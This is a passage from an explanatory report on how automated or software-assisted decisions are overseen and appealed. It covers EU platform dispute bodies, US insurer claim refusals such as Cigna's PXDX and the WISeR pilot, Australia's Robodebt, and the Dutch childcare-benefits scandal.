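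Disputes over posts that platforms left up have had less success. The Centre sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaigning organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram. The Centre had reviewed 20 by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decision in every case, but several of the posts were still online.

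No complete figure for implementation exists, because platforms do not consistently tell Appeals Centre Europe what they did. By August 2025, Meta had implemented around 100 reversals, about half of those it had answered, and TikTok had implemented 10 of 20. Going by the percentages it published, the Centre had ruled against Meta about 1,000 times by then, mostly by default, so Meta had implemented only about one ruling in ten. Meta may have acted on others later, since hundreds of the rulings were only weeks old.

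User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, tracks implementation more systematically, and its results for Meta are similar. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok handled nearly 90% of cases in line with User Rights' conclusions, while Meta did so in about 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. By a stricter measure, complainants got the outcome they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so both employers have an interest in platforms taking the system seriously. But the choice of measure can't explain so large a gap between TikTok and Meta.

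Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the decisions matter even though they are not binding, because they push platforms to reconsider and, when read together, reveal recurring failures. The Act also names compliance with such decisions as one way for large platforms to reduce the risks their services create. In April the Centre gave European regulators its evidence from the three organisations. If regulators act on it, the evidence could eventually help more people than the individual rulings do.

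The dispute bodies overturn far fewer decisions than the platforms reverse themselves. According to Commission figures in eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems and won about 30% of the time, or about 50 million reversals.

### The other certified bodies

The shortage of information extends beyond Dublin. User Rights received 8,749 cases and found 4,281 inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. It judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, almost always in the user's favour. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases.

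The dispute body at Austria's regulator RTR reported that a complicated registration process for platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. Hungary's body had a dedicated system for receiving cases from its main platform, but Eder and colleagues say the system had technical problems throughout 2025.

User Rights also sends platforms the user's explanation at the start of a case and invites them to reverse their decision before it rules. Early reversals ended 35.8% of its completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia closed 16 of 165 cases this way. An early reversal gives the user a result without taking much of a reviewer's time, so inviting one is probably the easiest improvement for the other bodies to make.

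### Who supervises the dispute bodies

Each body must report every year to the regulator that certified it, giving at least the number of disputes, their outcomes, the average time taken to resolve them and any difficulties. The regulator publishes its own assessment every two years. It can investigate a body on its own initiative or after a complaint. If it finds that the body no longer meets the conditions for certification, it must revoke the certificate, but only after giving the body a chance to respond.

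A regulator could use these powers to remove a body that had become slow or dependent on a platform. They are less suited to catching a body that decides badly, because the required statistics don't measure whether its rulings are correct. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, warned in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the law's requirement of "necessary" expertise was vague and that uneven expertise could produce inconsistent rulings. The association represents companies under review, but its concern is reasonable. Freshfields observes that some bodies check only whether the platform applied its rules correctly, while others also seem to weigh fundamental rights. A regulator could test for inconsistency by having a second panel re-decide a few hundred randomly chosen cases.

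Appeals Centre Europe's independence from Meta also needs watching, because the Centre began with a one-time grant from the Oversight Board's Meta-funded trust, and Hughes was the Board's founding director. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that the Centre has insisted it will be independent of Meta. Its decisions give no sign of favouritism. When it reviewed posts that Instagram had left up, it overturned Meta's decision 71% of the time, a higher rate than for TikTok or YouTube.

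Revoking a dispute body's certificate doesn't stop a platform from withholding evidence. Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but in October 2025 Freshfields still found it largely unclear what good faith required in practice. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the system by taking 50 cases to four certified bodies. In *Rights without reach* (2025), it concluded that the Act may fail to protect users without clear standards, consistent monitoring of platforms and enough resources for supervision. Regulators, platforms, dispute bodies and the Commission are now working on recommended practices, including a way to review account suspensions, which Hughes was still waiting for in June 2026.

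## Health-insurance refusals in the United States: doctors' signatures and outside appeals

Americans have a stronger remedy when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment than Europeans have when a platform deletes their posts, because a doctor from outside the company can review the refusal and the insurer must obey the ruling. In many states, a company doctor must also review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. But the company doctor may sign the refusal without looking at the claim, and most patients never appeal.

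### From a request to an outside ruling

In prior authorization, the patient's doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In other cases, the doctor treats the patient first and then sends a claim. Software can compare the request or claim with the insurer's coverage rules and then either approve it or pass it to a nurse or a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims.

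If the insurer decides that the treatment is not medically necessary, the patient or doctor can make an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If that fails, the case can go to external review by an independent doctor. Federal rules limit how long each step may take. These are the usual limits for treatment that the patient has not yet had:

| Step | Most private plans | Medicare Advantage |
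|---|---|---|
| Insurer's first decision | 15 days | 7 days (14 before 2026) |
| Internal appeal | 30 days | 30 days |
| External review | 45 days, if the patient requests it | 30 days, automatic |
| Each step in an urgent case | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled. First decisions usually come well within the time limits. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, put the median time at about one day in 2025. Appeals take much longer. A patient with a private plan who appeals at once can still wait 90 days for an outside ruling, and an internal appeal about treatment already given can take 60 days instead of 30.

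The insurer usually pays for external review but does not always choose the reviewer. Where a state runs the process, its insurance regulator typically assigns each case to an accredited review company, at random or in rotation. Many employers fund their own health plans. Under the federal process, each of these plans hires at least three review companies and rotates cases among them. The plan is not allowed to reward the companies for upholding refusals, but it can decide whose contract to renew. In Medicare Advantage, the government hires and pays the reviewer, so the insurer has no such influence.

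### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per refusal

More than a decade ago the insurer Cigna introduced a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim was for a test or treatment not listed for the patient's diagnosis, software marked the claim for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusal.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor described clicking through fifty in ten seconds.

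At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, still a short time to read a medical record and check it against a policy, they would take 25,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for about 70 doctors. Three medical directors together signed roughly 264,000 PXDX refusals in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Cigna has also described PXDX as simple matching of codes, not AI. That may well be true, but it makes little difference to the patient, because even simple software has made the decision if the doctor adds nothing to the result.

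The claim that PXDX existed to speed up payment is harder to accept. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, told ProPublica that the company had been paying these claims before. A 2014 Cigna presentation supports him in the case of a test for nerve damage, which Cigna was then paying for every time without review. Cigna expected that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went ahead.

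That is about $135 saved per refusal. According to former executives, an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna would therefore have lost money by reviewing these claims properly and refusing them. Small claims had been cheaper to pay than to review and refuse, which protected patients, and PXDX removed that protection.

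A quick refusal can still be correct. Medicare uses software to block wrongly coded claims, though not to refuse payment on medical grounds. The risk lies in cases that nobody foresaw when drawing up the list. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

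### What happens when few patients appeal

Van Terheyden was unusual in pursuing the case so far. One Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. On that estimate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without another review.

Appeals are somewhat more common in Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counted 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so refusals.

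In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF. These figures cover fewer insurers than the 2024 figures and leave out urgent requests, so they do not establish that refusals rose or that appeals became less successful. Insurers did not have to publish how many refusals people appealed, so the latest figure for the share appealed is 11.5%, from 2024.

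KFF notes that some refusals are reversed because the first request lacked a document, so these overturn rates are not error rates. But so many refusals were never appealed that even a low error rate among them would matter. If one in ten was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the refusals reversed on appeal.

A low appeal rate also weakens the insurer's reason to avoid mistakes. In an invented example, an insurer wrongly refuses a $300 claim, each appeal costs it $500 to handle, and every appeal succeeds. If 5% of patients appeal, the insurer keeps an average of $285 per refusal and spends $25 on appeals, for a gain of $260. Wrong refusals lose money only if more than 37.5% of patients appeal. Fines or lost customers would change the result. Howrigon described much the same reasoning: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

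Automatic external review may lead insurers to reverse more of their own refusals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, neither of which has automatic external review. KFF cites a suggestion by the health department's inspector general that insurers may examine their refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. The three programmes also serve different patients, which may explain part of the gap. Automatic review begins only after a first appeal, so it doesn't reach the nearly nine in ten refusals that nobody contests.

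### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients recovering from a stroke or a fall often need weeks in a nursing home, and if their insurer stops paying, they may have to leave or pay the bill themselves. UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, has used a program called nH Predict to forecast what care these patients will need. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 concerns how the company used the forecasts.

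The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny coverage in breach of their insurance contracts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Their complaint put the program's error rate at 90%, but based that figure on refusals reversed on appeal. The suit followed an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. As InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts, STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days. If that is right, staff could formally override the forecast, but doing so often would make them miss the goal.

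UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services company, calls the program a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

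No court has yet decided which side is right. On February 13, 2025, a judge let some of the claims proceed, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the forecasts, which would be much better evidence than either side's description of the program.

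The case remains a proposed class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14, 2026, to submit expert evidence supporting class certification. In August the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The first-named plaintiff is the estate of a patient who has died, so a ruling can no longer affect his care.

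Insurers differ widely in how often they refuse requests for nursing care. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) describes a report by the health department's inspector general on 19 Medicare Advantage organisations. In June 2024 they refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities overall, but individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%, and the three largest refused more than most of the others. Differences in patients seem unlikely to explain the whole range. However, the figures do not show which refusals were wrong or what part software played in them.

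### WISeR: contractors who earn money from refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had required prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

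The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review a request before the contractor refuses it on medical grounds. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim refused, a risk many clinics may be unwilling to take.

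A contractor that refuses a request can earn a share of the money Medicare is assumed to have saved. CMS calculates the payment as

P = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

where B is the average Medicare spending associated with the treatment in that area, d is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused before the pilot, and q is a quality multiplier between 0.9 and 1. For a treatment with B of $2,000 and d of 10%, the contractor receives $450 with the best quality score and $405 with the worst. It receives nothing for an approval.

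CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other safeguards discourage wrong refusals. CMS audits the contractors and can withhold payment or remove them from the pilot. CMS pays only once per patient and treatment, so a contractor that refuses carelessly must handle resubmissions at its own expense. The contractor also loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.

The loss of payment after a successful appeal is probably a weak deterrent. According to KFF, people appealed 6.4% of prior authorization refusals in traditional Medicare in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, so less than 2% of refusals were reversed. At that rate, contractors would keep nearly all their payments. The 2022 figures cover different treatments, but the new appeal route doesn't look any easier. Most of the check on contractors will have to come from resubmission and from audits, which can cover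 refusals that nobody has contested.

There is some evidence that a second review changes many results. In Texas, the pilot's contractors initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis, as described by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the pilot's records and reports, based on them, that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

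Spending five minutes on each of those 20,000 refusals would take about 1,700 hours, the working time of four clinicians over the three months. Even half an hour on each would require only about 22 clinicians. The contractors should therefore be able to afford a real review of each refusal, unlike Cigna, whose claims were small. If their clinicians approve bad refusals anyway, the more likely causes are how CMS pays the contractors and reviewers' tendency to defer to software.

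The contractors have had more obvious trouble with speed. CMS asked four of the six for information or corrective plans, according to records that EFF obtained. One of them, Virtix, had to submit a corrective plan because it missed basic deadlines. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, points out that CMS's findings concerned Virtix's operations and not the accuracy of its AI. *WISeR Introduces Prior Authorization Requirements into Traditional Medicare* (2026), a press release from Citizens' Council for Health Freedom, which opposes the pilot, cites data that Senator Maria Cantwell gathered from 16 hospitals in Washington state. According to those data, approvals that had taken one to three days were taking 15 to 20. The three-day limit applies to each submission, so a request that is submitted several times can take weeks even if the contractor always meets the limit.

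This can mean extra trips for patients as well as waiting. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours every three months for a spinal injection. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval, so he had to make the trip again about a month later.

The first measurements show that the pilot has reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett, two health researchers, compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5%, relative to what the trend elsewhere would predict. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the care patients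 missed was wasteful or necessary. The pilot cannot count as a success until somebody checks the patients' records to find out.

In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar funding for the pilot, as National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports, but Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, internal documents show that CMS plans to add more treatments. CMS is exempting doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% approved. This should spare careful doctors much paperwork and leave reviewers more time for doubtful requests.

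### Does a rule that a doctor must decide change anything?

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the act, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI or other software in the review, but the tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data.

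The law's requirement to consider the individual patient is more useful than its rule that only a doctor may refuse coverage. That rule would not have stopped PXDX, since a doctor had signed every refusal. The law sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who trusts the software can still approve its recommendation in seconds.

Older rules already required more than a signature. California insurers had to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim, and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that reviews lasting seconds were hard to reconcile with this. Maryland's regulator said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law. Both were responding to reporters' descriptions of Cigna's PXDX software, which the company had by then used for more than ten years.

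Regulators could have learned about the problem much earlier by asking for the scorecards that Cigna sent its medical directors every month, which showed how many PXDX cases each had closed. A state that collected such scorecards could find a doctor with 60,000 refusals in a month without opening any patient's file. However, state insurance laws generally do not govern plans that employers fund themselves, which KFF notes cover most workers insured through a private employer.

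Insurers could afford a requirement that doctors spend more time reviewing large claims. Spending five minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 would take about 340,000 hours, a year's work for some 200 full-time doctors, in a programme with 33 million members. For small claims, a real review might cost more than the treatment, and many insurers would probably go back to paying them. Alan Muney, who led the development of PXDX, argued that manual review would add administrative expense and that refusing unnecessary care keeps costs down for everyone. His argument has some force when the list is right, but finding out how often it is right requires reviewing actual cases.

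A minimum time would also be easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. Regulators would learn more by having independent doctors re-decide a random sample of each insurer's refusals.

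## Unlawful welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands: when the overseers failed

The Australian government's software calculated welfare debts by a method that a tribunal ruled unlawful in March 2017. The government kept using the method until November 2019, much as a health insurer that loses an appeal can pay for one patient's treatment and keep refusing everyone else's. In the Netherlands, parents who took the tax authority to court over childcare benefits usually lost, because the highest administrative court had decided that the law left no room for leniency. Both scandals led to inquiries into the overseers as well as the officials.

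### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office gave the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, annual income figures. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income unless the person proved otherwise.

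Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no income. Averaging the year's A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$500 for each. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, or a debt of A$2,600 in total, though the person owes nothing.

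Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income never changes, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the public inquiry into Robodebt, says officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. In 2014 the welfare department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. In a pilot the next year, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, and so did not correct the figures.

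Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that the government used averaging to raise A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is about A$4,000 each. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* says the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, and by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two whose families had named the scheme as a factor.

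### Lawyers who gave the right answer in 2014

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, traced how each of the scheme's overseers failed to stop it. The first were lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law. In 2014 they advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with that law. In January 2015 another official in the department strongly advised against the proposal.

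The Department of Human Services removed references to "averaging" and "smoothing" from drafts of the proposal but kept the method. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 included a promise that the department would not change how it assessed income. Ministers who had not followed the proposal's development therefore had little reason to ask for the legal advice.

The lawyers had no power to stop the scheme, and the only people who read their advice were officials under pressure to find savings. In January 2017, amid public criticism, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, because the department had never obtained any on its use in Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, had the work stopped because she was concerned it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption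 commission later made no finding of corruption against her. The department's own lawyers had found only weak arguments for averaging, but their chief never advised the executives in writing to seek an independent opinion.

### Tribunal rulings that the public could not read

People who disputed a debt could ask the department to reconsider, and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal made the decision afresh, rather than only checking whether an official had followed the rules, and the result was binding in that person's case. But it heard welfare appeals at two levels, and the first level did not publish its decisions.

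On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and longstanding tribunal member, set aside a Robodebt debt. He reasoned that an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove the debt. He made five such decisions that year. The department could have appealed to the second level, where the case would have become public, but it never did, and the government avoided bad publicity. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

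Some officials may not have known what the tribunal was deciding. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme. The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for studying tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior staff. But this disorganisation hardly explains why the rulings changed nothing for more than two and a half years.

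In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from Parliament, the minister Bill Shorten cites 424 tribunal cases, about one for every thousand people with a debt. Shorten belonged to the party that had opposed the scheme, but even if he left some cases out, most people with a debt never reached a tribunal member who might have cancelled it.

More tribunal members would have shortened any wait for people who appealed, but would not have changed the software. Robodebt recipients needed the government to apply one of Carney's decisions to everyone. Recent figures also suggest that the tribunal is shorter of capacity for immigration cases than for welfare appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that in the eleven months to May 2024, the tribunal received 9,068 cases about Services Australia, the successor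 to Human Services, and finished 10,682. The median case took 16 weeks. Immigration and citizenship cases took a median of 127 weeks, and almost 60,000 were still waiting, so those applicants might reasonably want more tribunal members.

### What the Ombudsman was missing, and what he left out

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. Unlike a tribunal member, he can examine a whole scheme. In early 2017 his office began investigating Robodebt on its own initiative, which gave it a chance to raise the issue that the tribunal could settle only for individual appellants.

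Officials from Social Services who met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, then left the advice out of a written response on 23 February. A second response, on 1 March, discussed the advice but claimed that it concerned a different proposal, and that Human Services had since adjusted its use of averaging, so new legislation was no longer necessary. The commission concluded that Wilson knew these claims were misleading.

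Carney, a tribunal member, made his first decision a week later. He ruled in private that the legal problem remained, while the Ombudsman's office was reading assurances that it had been resolved.

The deception does not excuse everything the Ombudsman's office did next. A draft of its report discussed the scheme's legality, but the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published the report in April without that passage. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission thought that he could have taken steps to get the question resolved, and that not having done so was no reason to leave the passage out. He could, for example, have had the question referred to the tribunal. Even without an answer, he could have told the public that the question was open.

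The report instead gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy which enabled it to continue", and the Royal Commission thought the investigation did more harm than good. Ministers and officials could answer critics by saying that an independent overseer had examined the scheme. A report can be worse than no report if it does not say when the overseer lacked the evidence to judge something.

In 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This step resembled the doctors' signatures on Cigna's refusals, with the added problem that even a careful official could not make the method lawful. An official who confirmed that the division was correct would still have sent out a false debt.

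### The case that ended the scheme

A court could settle the law for everyone, but somebody had to bring a case and keep it going until judgment. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse in Melbourne, sued in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government then reduced her debt to zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Cancelling one debt of a few thousand dollars is a cheap way to avoid a precedent that could cost more than a billion.

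In November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no legal basis for her averaged debt. The Federal Court made a declaration to that effect, and the scheme ended in 2020. A judge who later approved a class-action settlement said the government could have spared people hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed, appealing to a court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

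Thirty-two months passed between Carney's first ruling and the concession in court. Neither the tribunal nor the court needed nearly that long to understand the error, which can be stated in one sentence. The time was spent waiting for a litigant whose case the government could not or would not get rid of.

### Investigating the people who investigated

The government that took office in 2022 had promised the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme during its election campaign, so the voters whom Hurwicz placed at the top of the chain of guardians did play a part. The commission was far better equipped than the Ombudsman. It issued 380 formal notices for information and documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. In July 2023 it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission for possible investigation. Their names remained secret, but Monash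 Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who was minister for social services in 2015.

In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate the Robodebt referrals. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its reasons at length. The commission said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence because the Royal Commission had already explored the officials' conduct. It said repeated investigations would be oppressive and might reach inconsistent results. It also said it could not punish anyone or compensate the victims. These were serious arguments, though the last would apply to any investigation it opened.

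The commissioner, Paul Brereton, had a conflict of interest because, as Jones points out, he knew Campbell from the Army Reserve, and he had delegated the decision to a deputy. After hundreds of complaints, Gail Furness, the inspector who oversees the commission, examined how it had reached the decision. In October 2024 she found that Brereton had remained too involved, taking part in discussions and helping to settle the wording of the reasons. Furness classed this as officer misconduct, meaning a mistake rather than deliberate wrongdoing. She made her finding on the grounds of apparent bias and did not decide whether the commission had been right to refuse to investigate. The commission then brought in Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, who decided that it should investigate after all.

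The National Anti-Corruption Commission began its investigation on 4 April 2025 and, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. It published the results on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had told colleagues at Social Services in 2015 that the proposal would not involve averaging when he knew that it would. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison.

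These findings undercut the main reason for the original refusal. Withnell told the new investigation that he had written the changes that hid the averaging and had always known it was part of the proposal. Wilson accepted that she had probably left out the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission relied on both admissions, so the investigation did produce significant new evidence.

Witnesses have to answer the commission's questions, so the law prevents prosecutors from using their answers, including these admissions, against them in a criminal trial. The commission thought that without the admissions a jury would have reasonable doubt about both officials, so it referred neither to the prosecutors. Nine years after the Ombudsman was misled, there is an official finding about who did it, but nobody faces a criminal charge for it.

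The two inquiries also disagreed about whether Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. The Royal Commission thought he had, but the anti-corruption commission was not satisfied of this, because by then colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the later report cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The anti-corruption commission had evidence that the Royal Commission lacked and a narrower question to answer, so the disagreement need not mean that either was careless, but the later finding is not final merely because it came later.

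Outsiders can only partly check the result. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the decision to hear the witnesses in private. The deputy commissioner in charge, Kylie Kilgour, thought public hearings required exceptional circumstances and might prejudice later trials. The article responds that the equivalent body in New South Wales has held public hearings and politicians have still been convicted. The commission published a 445-page report setting out the evidence for its findings, but nobody outside the room saw how the witnesses answered.

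The Inspector's supervision had its limits too. Furness had opened a separate inquiry into Brereton's links with the defence force but dropped it after he resigned, according to Michael West Media's opinion piece *Systemic corruption at the NACC is a culture not a legalistic nuance*. She regarded the matter as being about one person and settled by his departure. The piece rejects that reasoning. His resignation left unanswered whether the commission's rules on conflicts of interest had worked.

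### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the account after the year ended. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model, software that learned from past cases, to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship, and that the officials reviewing an application could not see why it had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

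The model only selected people for checks, and it did not select everyone who was checked. Many families got into trouble through group investigations, in which officials who suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped its customers' benefits. The families' ruin came from the rule that the authority applied once it had found a fault.

Suppose a hypothetical family has childcare costs of €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000, but they can prove that they paid only €1,500. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would be reduced in line with the missing €500, and they would repay about €417. The tax authority would have demanded the whole €10,000. It treated a missing signature or receipt in much the same way, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros after several years of benefits.

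Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for most disputes with the government. Through most of the 2010s the Council held that the law required full recovery, and that neither the authority nor a judge could reduce the sum because of hardship. Most district judges followed these rulings. Some ruled more leniently, but the Council overturned them, so even parents with a good lawyer and a sympathetic judge lost on appeal. The Council's precedent spread a harsh ruling to other cases, just as some of the Oversight Board's have spread correct ones.

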